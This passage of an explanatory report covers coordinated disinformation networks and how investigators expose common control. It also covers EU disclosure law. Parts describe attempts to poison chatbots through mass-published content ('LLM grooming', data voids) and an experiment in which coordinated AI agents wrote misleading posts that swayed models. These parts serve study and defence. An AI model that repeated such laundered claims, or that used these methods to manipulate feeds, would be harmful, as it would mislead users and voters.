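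The experiment tested 14 models on 1,090 rumours from six news events. Twelve of the models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. For the Charlie Hebdo rumours, the acceptance rate was 26.8% when one agent wrote the misleading posts from a single prompt, and 77.0% when the full system coordinated AI agents to write, arrange and check them.

Consulting more AI models was only a limited defence. Hu and colleagues had five AI analysts read each feed separately and then took a majority vote, or asked another model to review their reports. Acceptance of the rumour remained above 50%, probably because all five analysts had read the same misleading posts. A program that checked whether any single post directly supported the rumour improved the accuracy of decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. The program did not need to know who ran the accounts, so it is useful even when common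 control cannot be proved.

### Chatbots and partisan sites

Outside the laboratory, a chatbot's answers depend heavily on which pages its search tool finds. NPR found in October 2026 that ChatGPT used pro-Democratic sites of unknown origin as sources, while Google's products avoided promoting them. A user who saw such a site in ChatGPT's answer might reasonably have taken its inclusion as a sign that it could be trusted.

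Google may have excluded the sites without knowing who ran them, because a search company can exclude a page for being new, having few links from other sites or looking like spam. Google has done worse with other networks, and its Discover service recommended many AI-generated French news sites. The finding also doesn't show that ChatGPT favours Democratic sites over Republican ones, which would require comparing similar networks on both sides.

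Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in search, according to *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026). Southern also points to a Cornell Tech paper on why such a rule is hard to enforce at the source.

Even professionals can mistake a search engine's answer for independent confirmation. *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026) is a ProPublica reporter's account of fearing, as he finished a story, that he had missed something major. He had run into a feedback loop between a real company's fictional website and Google's unreliable answers. The phone numbers listed online for a supposed multinational oil storage company also belonged to a Houston baklava caterer, a Dallas-area taxi service and a doctor's office. Unlike an investigative reporter, most people who ask a search engine a question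 do not have the time or the habit to follow up such details.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of around 150 sites in dozens of languages, may be the best-known attempt to get one operator's claims into chatbots. The sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, traced the sites to TigerWeb, a web company in Crimea.

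In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites were hard to navigate and seemed to have few human readers. The group suggested that the articles might be meant for the software that collects text for AI models, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

This is a plausible explanation for publishing so much that so few people read. A remark by CopyCop's alleged operator, John Mark Dougan, gives it some support. He told an audience in Moscow in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. But his remark is evidence of what people in that circle hoped to achieve, not of why TigerWeb built its sites. The sites could also have been meant to improve search rankings, or to impress whoever paid for them with a large number of articles.

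In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time, and seven of the ten cited Pravda articles directly. However, NewsGuard had chosen claims that it knew the network was promoting, and only some of its prompts were neutral questions. Others assumed the claim was true or asked the chatbot to write an article supporting it. The results are evidence of what can happen on those subjects, but they greatly exaggerate how often an ordinary user would encounter the network.

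Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reached a much less alarming conclusion in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review later that year. In their smaller audit of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, mostly with a warning that the claims were disputed or unverified. The chatbots tended to cite the network on narrow questions that reliable outlets had barely covered. Alyukov's team thinks these gaps, known as data voids, explain the citations better than successful grooming does.

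In October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue published a larger test, with 300 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. About 18% of answers from four chatbots cited sources with ties to the Russian state, a category much wider than the Pravda network. The chatbots cited such sources in just over 10% of answers to neutral questions and about a quarter of answers to questions that asked them to support a pro-Russian claim. This suggests that the earlier audits disagreed partly because their questions were worded differently. The companies have since replaced the chatbots in all three tests, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current products.

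None of the audits can show whether the network has changed what models learn. A chatbot that links to a Pravda page has usually found it through a web search, and might have done so even if its training data contained no Pravda articles. To test for grooming, researchers would need to turn off web search, or compare models trained with and without the network's text.

The two explanations are also compatible, since an operator can look for subjects with little reliable coverage and fill the gap on purpose. If chatbots cite the Pravda network mainly where there is little else to cite, the danger is small for questions about major events but larger for questions about an obscure claim or a local official. Many American front outlets cover state and local politics, often in places where newspapers have closed. A few of them could supply most of what a chatbot finds about a minor candidate,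 leaving few independent reports to compare them with.

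## How do investigators expose common control?

Investigators try to establish whether the sources in a suspected network are linked, who operates them, and who sponsors the operator. Viginum, for example, traced the Pravda network to a web company in Crimea, but that doesn't reveal who pays the company. Public traces are often enough to show a link, but they identify the operator less often. Evidence about the sponsor usually comes from payment records, a leak or a search warrant.

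### What websites give away

A site that sells advertising or counts its visitors usually contains an account number for the service it uses. Google uses this number in AdSense to determine whom to pay, and in Google Analytics to determine who should see the visitor figures. Two sites with the same AdSense number send their advertising income to the same account, which has one holder, who can't transfer it to another person.

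Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Google's Publisher-specific IDs to Detect Website Administration*, set out to visit the 962,000 most popular websites and found at least one of these IDs on 525,493 of them. They linked sites that shared IDs, gave more weight to pairs that shared several, and kept only the strongest 5% of the links. This produced 2,369 groups, most of them pairs. For 112 of the groups, the researchers confirmed by hand that one legal entity owned all the sites. One group contained 73 Australian news sites. Another had more than 140 sites for singers and bands on different record labels, all of which belonged to Warner Music Group.

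Sites can also share a number for innocent reasons. Some companies manage advertising for thousands of unrelated publishers and put their own number on every site. The number for Google's Blogger service appeared on more than 364,000 sites, which makes it almost worthless as evidence of a link. A number found on only six sites is good evidence, although a web designer may have copied code from an old project and forgotten to change the number, or a site's new owner may have left the previous owner's number in place.

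The table ranks the main kinds of trace, from strongest to weakest, assuming that each is genuine.

| Trace | What it can show | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment records | Who paid whom, and sometimes for what | The payer bought an ordinary service |
| Ad-library entry | Who paid to promote a site | An agency placed the ads for a client |
| Shared advertising or analytics account | One account receives the money or visitor data | A web agency or advertising middleman serves both sites |
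| Company filings | The registered owner and directors | Thousands of companies use the same address |
| Domain registration | Who registered the site's name, and when | A reseller registered names for many customers |
| Server address or security certificate | The sites use the same hosting | Unrelated customers share a host |
| Reused code or design | The sites share a developer or software | Both bought the same template |
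| Same choice of stories | The sites draw on the same material | Both follow the news or use the same wire agency |

The ranking of evidence can change from case to case. A custom-made error page that appears on only three sites is better evidence than a server address that thousands of sites share. The Information Laundromat, a free tool from two research organisations and the University of Amsterdam, lists security certificates in its top tier of evidence, with a warning that services such as Cloudflare, which protects sites from attack, give the same certificate to unrelated customers.

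Several weak traces can together make a strong case, but only if they don't share an innocent explanation. If one web agency built two sites, it may have given both the same template, host and analytics account. Counting those as three separate clues is the same mistake as counting three copies of a story as three reports.

Comparing the stories that websites carry is useful mainly for finding sites that might be under common control. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025) grouped websites this way and found a set of 338 with names like South Indy News and North Alaska News. But the same method grouped together 885 fairly mainstream and tabloid sites, whose top stories were about the Kardashians.

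Technical traces are also becoming scarcer. Indicator, a publication that trains journalists in online investigation, explains that privacy services now hide most registrants' names, and that website builders such as Wix make unrelated sites look alike. Google has also changed how it handles analytics numbers. Recorded Future (2024) reports that CopyCop had begun to move away from Google Analytics by 2024. Investigators can sometimes recover older traces from web archives, because a site's operator can't easily change copies that someone else saved.

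### Doppelgänger's layers

Doppelgänger is a Russian campaign that has run since 2022. It copies the websites of real outlets, such as Der Spiegel and Le Monde, and also publishes sites under names of its own. Bernhard, Hock and Thust (2024), in *Inside Doppelganger*, followed a link to a fake Spiegel article that said Germany had frozen pensions to pay for weapons for Ukraine. Using an analysis by the Swedish nonprofit Qurium, they found that a click went through four stages:

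1. It opened one of thousands of disposable web addresses, which fake accounts had posted on X and Facebook.
2. That address forwarded the visitor to one of a smaller set, about a tenth as many.
3. Those addresses all led to just four others, where software checked which country the visitor was in.
4. Visitors in Germany reached the fake article, while everyone else was sent to a random site.

The layers of redirects hide the fake sites from casual inspection, but they also give investigators good evidence of a link. Thousands of unrelated addresses would be very unlikely to all send their visitors through the same four addresses by chance. One customer of a data centre in Finland ran all four.

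The identity of the companies that carried the traffic is much weaker evidence of common control. The head of Aurologic, a German network company, traced the link in front of the reporters and was surprised to find that it ran through his own network. He said he knew of no customer who supported the campaign. Hetzner, the German company behind the Finnish data centre, also said it had not known about the campaign. Both statements could be true, because hosting companies have many customers and often deal only with a customer's reseller.

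Company filings didn't settle who was in charge either. Hundreds of the disposable addresses were with TNSecurity, a British company that shared its registered London address with well over 5,000 others. The register listed its owner as an 18-year-old Latvian. Bernhard and colleagues found that she might come from Pskov, in Russia, and couldn't establish whether she controlled the company, so she may not have been the beneficial owner.

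DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) examined 48 of the campaign's domain names. The names belonged to three groups of sites: central sites under the brand Reliable Recent News (RRN), front outlets such as 50 States of Lie, and copies of real news sites, which accounted for about 60% of the names. The operators registered many of the names in two bursts, in mid-2022 and September 2024. After the authorities seized a site, its name often reappeared with a different ending, such as .so in place of .media.

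DomainTools, a security company, treats a domain name that returns in this way as very strong evidence of the same operator. It usually is, but anyone can register an unused name. DomainTools notes that unknown people took over one of the old RRN addresses and now use it to expose the campaign.

The servers' locations are weaker evidence of a Russian operator than DomainTools suggests. It found few signs of Russian hosting and considered this consistent with a Russian operator hiding its origins. The finding hardly helps to identify one, because Russian hosting would also have been consistent with a Russian operator. A somewhat better clue is that someone set up the central site's publishing system using an email account with the Russian company Yandex.

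Someone uploaded an uncropped screenshot to a Facebook advertisement by mistake, revealing a work chat on the Russian social network VK. The chat list used a Statue of Liberty to represent the United States, a pizza for Italy and a beer mug for Germany. This was good evidence that one team handled several countries, but it didn't show who employed the team.

The best evidence about the employer came from internal records. In the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), an FBI agent asked a court for permission to seize 32 of the campaign's domains. The agent said that three Russian organisations, including the public relations firm Social Design Agency, worked under the direction of the Russian Presidential Administration. The evidence included the firm's notes of strategy meetings with Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff.

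An affidavit presents only one side, and this one had to show only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at a criminal trial. VSquare reports that documents leaked separately to the news site Delfi Estonia also point to the Social Design Agency and the Presidential Administration. Internal documents like these are better evidence of who commissioned the work than of how well it succeeded, because a public relations firm has good reason to exaggerate its results to a client.

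### Seven sites and an American contractor

In April 2026, The Intercept's *These Middle Eastern News Sites Are Actually U.S. Government Propaganda Operations* examined Al-Fassel, which publishes in Arabic, and Pishtaz News, which publishes in Farsi. Both look like ordinary regional news sites. Their "About" pages say that they are "publicly funded from the budget of the United States Government", but their Instagram accounts don't mention this.

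The Intercept connected Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News to a group of sites that the US military had started around 2008. Some of those sites later named US Central Command (CENTCOM), which directs American forces in the Middle East, as their sponsor. The old and new sites had the same wording in their funding notices, the same readers' poll under each article and the same picture on the error page. Al-Fassel's posts on X often carried a location tag for Lutz, Florida, near CENTCOM's headquarters. Two of the three accounts that Pishtaz News followed on X were CENTCOM's. The Pentagon and CENTCOM did not respond to questions.

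Renée DiResta co-wrote a 2022 report on the earlier sites and the fake accounts that promoted them. In *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, a Lawfare article, DiResta (2026) describes finding version labels in the two sites' code that seemed to number the sites in a series. She searched for the same labels elsewhere and confirmed seven sites, whose subjects ranged from Chinese investment in Latin America to space. Two numbers in the series were missing, which suggests that at least two more sites exist or once existed.

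Four of the seven also shared a Google Tag Manager container, a package of code for managing a site's tracking and advertising tools. The same container was on Al-Mashareq, an older site that openly named CENTCOM as its sponsor. Google's advertising archive listed General Dynamics Information Technology, the contractor for the original programme, as the verified advertiser for all seven sites and for another site that openly belonged to CENTCOM.

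DiResta cautions that the advertisements don't prove who ordered the work or controlled the articles. The shared container doesn't prove this either, because a contractor could reuse its tools for several clients. Some of the sites cover Latin America and the Indo-Pacific, which are outside CENTCOM's area, so different commands may well have commissioned different sites.

Six of the 55 names that DiResta catalogued from bylines appeared on more than one of the sites, which could mean a shared newsroom or a few freelancers who write for several sites. DiResta couldn't verify 31 of the names, but some may belong to local writers who use pseudonyms for their safety.

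This case also shows how much easier the work is when a platform publishes its advertising records. DiResta could see who had paid for ads on Google, and Meta's archive showed which countries some of the ads had targeted. X has no comprehensive archive, so DiResta had to infer paid promotion from viewing figures. The Latin American site, Entorno Diario, received more than 56 million views on 227 posts, while its English-language account got 2,426 views on 135 posts of similar material. Paid promotion is the most plausible explanation, although the figures can't show who paid.

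### How coordination detection works

Social media accounts don't reveal their hosts or advertising numbers to outsiders, so researchers look for accounts that behave too similarly. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, describe a general method, which they tried on Twitter:

1. Choose a behaviour that independent users would rarely have in common, such as posting the same unusual images or retweeting the same obscure posts.
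2. Link each account to everything it did of that kind, leaving out accounts with too little activity to judge.
3. Give rare behaviours more weight than common ones.
4. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
5. Keep only the strongest links between accounts.
6. Identify the clusters of accounts that these links connect, and inspect them by hand.

The weighting makes a large difference. Suppose 800 of 1,000 accounts retweeted a celebrity's post, including accounts A, B and C. Each of these three also retweeted two obscure posts, each retweeted by only one other account. A and B have one obscure post in common, while A and C have none.

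If every post counts equally, the standard similarity score (cosine similarity, which runs from 0 to 1 here) is 0.67 for A and B and 0.33 for A and C. A common way of weighting is to take the logarithm of the number of accounts divided by the number that shared the post:

- Celebrity's post: ln(1,000/800) = 0.22
- Obscure post: ln(1,000/2) = 6.21

With these weights, the score for A and B is 0.50 and the score for A and C is below 0.001, so the celebrity's post no longer makes A and C look connected.

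Choosing which links between accounts to keep is harder. In a study of tweets about the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group, Pacheco and colleagues kept the strongest 0.5% of links. This rule excludes most coincidences, but it would keep 0.5% of the links even if nobody had coordinated. A better method would be to shuffle the data at random many times, see how similar accounts become by chance, and keep only the links stronger than that. Pacheco and colleagues suggested this as future work.

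Coordination detection can expose common control of sources that appear to be rivals. In one cluster, six Twitter accounts passed seven usernames among themselves, including one for a pro-Trump movement and one for an anti-Trump movement. Some accounts switched sides repeatedly. They seemed to be trying to raise money from both camps.

Investigators have to choose the right behaviour to search for. The German research centre CeMAS (2024) found that Doppelgänger's accounts on X divided the work, with one group usually publishing posts and another amplifying them. A search for accounts that retweet the same posts might find the amplifiers but miss the accounts that published the posts.

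Investigators can look for signs of common control by hand. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) linked 26 channels that published AI-generated news, some of it invented. Some videos on one channel still carried another channel's branding, and eight channels stopped posting and started again at the same time. The timing is stronger evidence than the branding, because separate content farms might steal each other's videos but would be unlikely to pause and resume together.

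### Accuracy against AI-written personas

Researchers rarely know for certain which real accounts are coordinated, so it is hard to measure how many a detector misses. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) avoided this problem by adding their own campaigns to a copy of real data from 195 public Telegram channels covering conflicts in the Middle East. An AI model wrote posts for the added channels, and most of these posts had little to do with the campaign. In some campaigns, each channel made the same invented claim in its own borrowed style, much as a set of personas would.

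Accuracy was the chance that a detector would rate a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting scored between 0.95 and 1 when the campaign showed the pattern they looked for, and about 0.5 when it didn't.

A newer detector, which compares the meaning of posts, did much better. It scored 1.00 on every campaign that posted its claims frequently, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. On a less active campaign with distinct personas, it still scored 0.87. But it did worse than that score suggests, because on average fewer than one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign.

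To catch 80% of the channels in that campaign, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the real ones. If all 195 real channels were active, that means about 32 false alarms for every eight campaign channels caught. The errors were also politically uneven. The detector flagged 27% of the channels aligned with Iran, but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. A detector based on word choice flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels during the war between Iran and Israel. With only eight Israeli channels, these percentages are rough, but a platform that removed the accounts these detectors flagged could easily punish one side more than the other.

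Real campaigns may be harder to find than these, because operators can use older accounts, while the added channels had only two weeks of history. They may also be easier to find, because many operators make little effort to hide. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) identified 734,173 coordinated accounts in Japanese-language discussion on X, and their behaviour looked like crude automation. X had already suspended 96.79% of them. However, a method that looks for repetitive behaviour will mostly find the less careful operators.

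*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that common tests of bot detectors overstate their performance by sampling accounts at random. It recommends training a detector on one election and testing it on later discussions or on another platform, because detectors often fail when personas change.

Another approach is to look for changes in an account's own habits, as *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) proposes. This might catch an operator who takes over an established account. DFRLab suspected something similar had happened to the older YouTube channels in the network it investigated, one of which dated from 2007. But people also change their habits when they move, get a new job or become interested in politics.

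### Why most flagged accounts may be innocent

As with model fingerprinting, even an accurate detector produces many false positives when its targets are rare. Suppose 1% of a platform's 100,000 accounts are coordinated, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would correctly flag 900 accounts and wrongly flag 1,980.

- Coordinated accounts flagged: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900
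- Other accounts flagged: 99,000 × 0.02 = 1,980
- Share of flagged accounts that are coordinated: 900 / 2,880 = 31%

More than two thirds of the flagged accounts are therefore innocent. If 10% of all accounts were coordinated, 83% of those the same detector flagged would be coordinated. If only 0.1% were, that share would fall to 4%. So a detector that does well on a sample with equal numbers of real and coordinated accounts may be nearly useless on a whole platform.

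Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few coordinated accounts. If the detector caught every coordinated account but wrongly flagged 2% of the others, only 34% of the accounts it flagged would be coordinated. If it caught 90% of the coordinated accounts and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, that share would be 90%.

A second test can also help. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated to the first's, about 95% of the accounts that failed both tests would be coordinated. But the errors probably are related. For example, members of a trade union who all post the same message at noon would look suspicious in both timing and wording.

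### Real people who act together

On one day before the 2018 midterm elections, the largest cluster that Pacheco and colleagues found had 404 accounts, all using an app called Backfire Trump. Whenever someone died from gun violence, the app posted a message to President Trump from its users' accounts. The detector correctly identified that the messages had a common origin, but the accounts may well have belonged to real people who had chosen to take part.

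Whether those 404 accounts count as one source depends on the claim. They were one source about any particular shooting, because the app supplied the message. But if the users were real, each account was separate evidence of public support for stricter gun laws. If one operator had invented all the accounts, they would have been one source for both claims.

A crowd can look organised even when nobody has organised it. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that viral trends and shared identities can make many people act alike. Buttons that share a news story with a ready-written message produce identical posts from people who have never met.

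It is especially hard to tell a campaign's members from people it has persuaded. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns on a simulated Telegram, where AI agents controlled all the channels. In each of two runs, the detector wrongly flagged about 65 ordinary channels, 11 of which had picked up and repeated the campaign's claim. On a real platform, the equivalent would be someone who read a false story, believed it and passed it on.

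Similar messages alone are a poor reason to remove an account or dismiss a protest. An investigator can contact some of the people, check whether their accounts existed before the campaign, and find out whether an organiser openly asked them to post. Fake identities or undisclosed payments are much better evidence of deception than identical slogans.

### Links, operators and sponsors

The evidence usually gets weaker as investigators move from linking sites to identifying who runs them and then who sponsors the operator. For example, investigators might be 90% sure that some sites are linked, 70% sure that a certain company runs them if they are linked, and 60% sure that a certain government pays the company if it does run them. The chance that all three conclusions are right is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 38%, so a headline naming the government would probably be wrong even though each step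 seemed more likely than not.

| Case | Linked? | Operator | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doppelgänger | Yes | Social Design Agency and others, according to the FBI | Russian Presidential Administration, according to internal records |
| Seven US-funded sites | Yes | Probably General Dynamics or another contractor | US government, by the sites' own notices, but the exact office is unknown |
| HaiEnergy | Yes | Unclear when first exposed | Unproven when first exposed |
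| AI-run YouTube channels | Very probably | Unknown | Unknown, and perhaps none |

HaiEnergy was a group of at least 72 false news sites that promoted the Chinese government's interests. The security company Mandiant found that the sites used the infrastructure of a Chinese public relations firm, Shanghai Haixun. In its first report, in 2022, Mandiant couldn't tell how far the firm was involved, or even whether it knew about the campaign. The content suited Beijing, but many people and companies might publish such content for profit or out of conviction, without instructions.

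A payment record can show that a client paid for publicity without showing that the client meant to deceive anyone. The Miami Herald describes a network of imitation news sites with technical links to two Chinese firms and ties to 30 Chinese companies. The evidence suggests that public relations and marketing businesses used the sites to fulfil contracts, but it isn't clear whether their clients knew the sites were fake.

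The order in which evidence weakens varies between cases. The seven American sites admit that the US government funds them, so their sponsor is clearer than their editors. For Doppelgänger, the notes of meetings with Kiriyenko were direct evidence about the sponsor, which investigators could never have got from a server address. With Acutus, by contrast, each further step towards OpenAI relied on business relationships and similar opinions.

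### Less data and fewer investigators

Platforms hold evidence that outsiders can't see, such as login records, phone numbers and payments. According to Lawfare, the Washington Post found that Facebook and Twitter had contacted the Pentagon about fake accounts they believed were linked to the military before researchers published their 2022 report. That report described the accounts in detail but did not formally attribute them to the US government.

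Outsiders can now see less than they could when Pacheco and colleagues did their work. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data for most researchers in 2023. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which journalists and researchers had used to search public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Academics and nonprofit researchers can apply to use its replacement, but most newsrooms can't. Telegram still lets researchers collect posts from public channels, which made the TeleTwin study possible, but it doesn't publish data about accounts it has removed.

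The missing data matters more for AI-written personas than for older networks. Olejnik and colleagues point out that a single plausible post reveals little. Researchers need to follow many accounts over time and across platforms. Some signs of coordination become clear only after the campaign has ended, when the platform may already have deleted the accounts.

Fewer people are also available to do this work. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which co-published the 2022 report, lost most of its staff in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional investigations, although Stanford denied closing the group because of outside pressure. In February 2025 the US attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and two months later the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation. Supporters of these closures argued that such work had encouraged the censorship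 of Americans. That concern is reasonable when detectors wrongly flag so many genuine accounts, but closing the offices also reduced the government's capacity to investigate foreign operators.

Researchers now have better access to some data. Since October 2025, the European Union's Digital Services Act has let approved researchers studying risks to the EU request non-public data from the largest platforms. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for shortcomings in its advertising archive and for obstructing researchers' access to public data. AI companies such as OpenAI publish evidence from operators' chatbot accounts, but outsiders can't check the accounts.

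## What must owners disclose by law?

The California Courier is a good test of disclosure law because it looks like ordinary state news but names no owner or funder. Most of its articles have no named author, although its Facebook page includes the line "Our mission is transparency". The Markup found that it had spent more than $80,000 since 2021 on Meta ads for its stories, many of which attacked California Democrats.

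The owner may be the Lincoln Media Foundation, the conservative group behind The Angeleno and the Keystone Courier. One of the California site's few named writers calls himself a "content creator" for the foundation. The site's Facebook page also promoted a documentary about the Pacific Palisades fire an hour after the foundation did, without mentioning the foundation. This is good evidence of a link but doesn't prove ownership. Neither organisation answered The Markup's questions.

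A disclosure law could require a seemingly independent site to name its legal owner, the people who control that owner, its donors, its sister sites or the buyer of its ads. No EU or US law requires all of these.

### Europe's ownership rule

The European Media Freedom Act comes closest. Article 6, which has applied since August 2025, requires media companies to make certain information "easily and directly accessible" to their audiences. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists:

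- the company's legal name and contact details
- direct and indirect owners whose shareholdings let them influence its operation and strategy, including any state owner
- its beneficial owners
- the yearly totals it receives from state advertising and from advertising by non-EU governments.

If the Courier were a European company that belonged to the foundation, it would have to name the foundation and the people who control it. It would not have to name the foundation's donors, which is a large omission because the foundation's yearly revenue grew from about $400,000 to nearly $4 million in three years, according to tax records that The Markup examined. Nor would it have to list the 27 other publications the foundation claims to have in seven states. To connect the sites, a reader would have to notice the same owner's name on two of them or look it up in the national ownership databases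 that Article 6 requires governments to create.

The rule also doesn't cover people who control a site's content without owning the site. A client who orders a single article, as a Republican operative did from Maine Business Daily, wouldn't appear in the site's disclosure.

An operator might argue that the act doesn't apply to sites like the Courier, which mostly exist to persuade people, not to earn money. The act covers professional media services as EU treaties define services, which normally means that somebody pays for them. EU courts have accepted payment from someone other than the audience, so donor funding might be enough, but the point is unsettled.

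Location is a bigger problem. MediaLaws' *How to interpret the duties of media service providers* concludes that the Article 6 duty probably depends on where the provider is established, although the EU had issued no guidance. On that reading, the duty does not cover an American site with European readers, or the imitation French newspapers that CopyCop runs from Russia.

MediaLaws also argues that people should be able to see the owner's name while reading the news. One Nation's small, faint footer on the Alaska Navigator might satisfy the words "easily and directly accessible", but it would hardly help readers do that.

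### How governments apply it

Before the act, only ten of the 27 EU countries had ownership disclosure laws that covered all kinds of media, according to MediaLaws. As an EU regulation, the act applies without a national law, but it sets no fine for an outlet that hides its owner. National governments have to provide the penalties and the ownership databases. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a network of rights groups, found slow progress in its *Media Freedom Report 2026*, which mainly covers 2025.

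| Country | What people could find out |
|---|---|
| Croatia | A platform launched in April 2025 gives registered owners and ten years of revenue, but the law doesn't define ultimate owners |
| Germany | Registers list shareholders and beneficial owners, who aren't always the people making decisions |
| Hungary | The media register contains contact details but no ownership structure |
| Italy | The regulator provides ownership data only on request |
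| Slovenia | A new law requires all direct and indirect owners, but the register wasn't ready |
| Spain | Outlets weren't publishing their beneficial owners, and there was no working public register |

According to *Media ownership databases*, Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, runs two databases on media ownership with Dublin City University. A planned law would require media companies to report changes, but Liberties warns that complex company structures can make Irish owners hard to identify.

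In the best-known enforcement action, the European Commission began an infringement procedure against Hungary in December 2025 by sending the government a letter of formal notice. Telex's *European Commission launches infringement procedure over conditions in Hungarian media* (2025) lists ownership transparency and the distribution of state advertising among several alleged failures. Hungary, which had already sued to annul the whole act, had two months to reply. The letter is only the first stage of a process that can end in court, and it is addressed to the government, not to outlets with hidden owners. Voters replaced that government in April 2026, and Liberties notes that the incoming prime minister, Péter Magyar, had promised to support press freedom.

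### The court ruling on ownership registers

Governments can build their media databases from existing company or anti-money-laundering registers, as the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom points out. But the EU's highest court made those registers much harder for the public to use.

An earlier EU anti-money-laundering law required every member state to let anyone look up a company's beneficial owners. In November 2022, in a case from Luxembourg, the EU Court of Justice struck down that requirement because unlimited public access seriously interfered with owners' privacy and, in the court's view, was not strictly necessary to fight money laundering. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers to the public within days, and other countries followed.

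The court accepted that journalists and campaign groups could have a legitimate interest in the information. A 2024 directive gives access to those who work on money laundering and related crimes, and governments had until July 2026 to apply its access rules. A reporter investigating a money launderer's newspaper should therefore qualify, but one who only suspects that two honest-looking newspapers share an owner has a weaker claim. Countries may also give less access than the directive requires. In its April report, Liberties described Greece's register as essentially limited to authorities and businesses legally required to check owners.

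Article 6 partly reverses the ruling for media companies by requiring them to publish the names themselves. The act's drafters anticipated a privacy challenge and asserted in the preamble that the benefits of disclosing media owners clearly outweigh the effects on privacy. There is a reasonable case for this, because people use the news, unlike most companies' products, to decide how to vote. But the assertion doesn't bind the court, which could still find that the act goes too far for some owners, such as someone with a small stake in a local magazine.

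### Political advertising in Europe

A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It fits the Courier's ads better than its articles. The official text on EUR-Lex exempts political opinions and other editorial content unless a third party specifically pays for them. An owner who finances a whole site could argue that no third party has paid for any particular article.

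The exemption can end when someone buys promotion for the article. An ad designed to influence an election must have a prominent label naming its sponsor and any entity that ultimately controls the sponsor. An attached notice must show the ad's cost, whether the money came from public or private sources, and whether it came from inside or outside the EU. If the foundation controlled the Courier and the Courier bought such an ad in France, readers would see both names beside the headline. This would be much more useful than a notice on an ownership page, since most readers of these sites probably arrive through ads.

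The regulation also bars most sponsors under non-EU control from buying ads about an election in the three months before it. But sponsors declare their own eligibility, and advertising companies only have to challenge declarations that are obviously wrong.

Meta and Google avoided the new duties by announcing they would stop selling political ads in the EU. The European Partnership for Democracy, a network of democracy organisations, warned that this could leave the regulation largely symbolic. Liberties, citing European Commission monitoring, reports that paid political influence in Hungary became harder to track after the companies' ban and relied more on indirect methods.

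*EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) describes how the bans worked during Cyprus's parliamentary election in May 2026. Two Cypriot researchers searched the platforms' ad archives for the names of parties and 753 candidates. They found at least 2,457 political ads that had passed Meta's checks, and 887 on TikTok, which had banned such ads worldwide in 2019. One candidate kept advertising on Meta after 19 violations. Five anonymous campaigns spread falsehoods about candidates and polls in the last days before the vote.

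The researchers found only one advertiser on Google that broke the ban, with 15 ads. Google verifies advertisers' identities, whereas Meta asked buyers whether an ad was political but didn't check whether the buyer was a candidate. Political advertisers may also have been less interested in Google, so identity checks may not explain the whole difference.

Meta and TikTok were able to remove the ads when pressed. Meta issued 687 takedown notices within 30 hours of meeting the researchers. But removing an ad does not reveal its sponsor to voters, and ads that escape the ban have no political label. If Meta enforces its ban badly, European voters may learn less about a front outlet's advertising than Californians can from Meta's archive of political ads.

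The European Commission launched a pilot of an EU-wide public archive of online political ads on 12 October 2026, according to its *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. The archive may soon give researchers a better tool, but the Commission had not yet announced when the first full version would start.

### Labels for AI-written news

Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated or altered it. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) confirms that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. A separate duty, which requires makers of older AI systems to put machine-readable marks in their output, was delayed until 2 December.

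The labelling duty has a large exception. A publisher needs no label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. This makes sense for a newspaper whose reporter uses AI to tidy a paragraph and whose editor answers for the result, but it also gives operators a convenient way to avoid the label.

A European operator with editing records like those of The Wire by Acutus could claim that an editor had reviewed every article. A regulator might reply that approving software's suggestions in under a minute isn't a real review, particularly if the software had flagged the article as still needing work.

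The second condition may be more of an obstacle for a hidden operator. To rely on the exception in a dispute, the operator would have to show that someone was responsible for the article, so a regulator could demand a name that readers never see. The rule is only four months old, and its effect will depend on whether regulators ask for those names.

A label also wouldn't reveal common ownership. One operator could honestly mark every article on fifty sites as AI-generated while still hiding that it ran all fifty. The label might not even apply to the California Courier, since The Markup could not establish whether any of its articles came from AI.

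### American company and tax records

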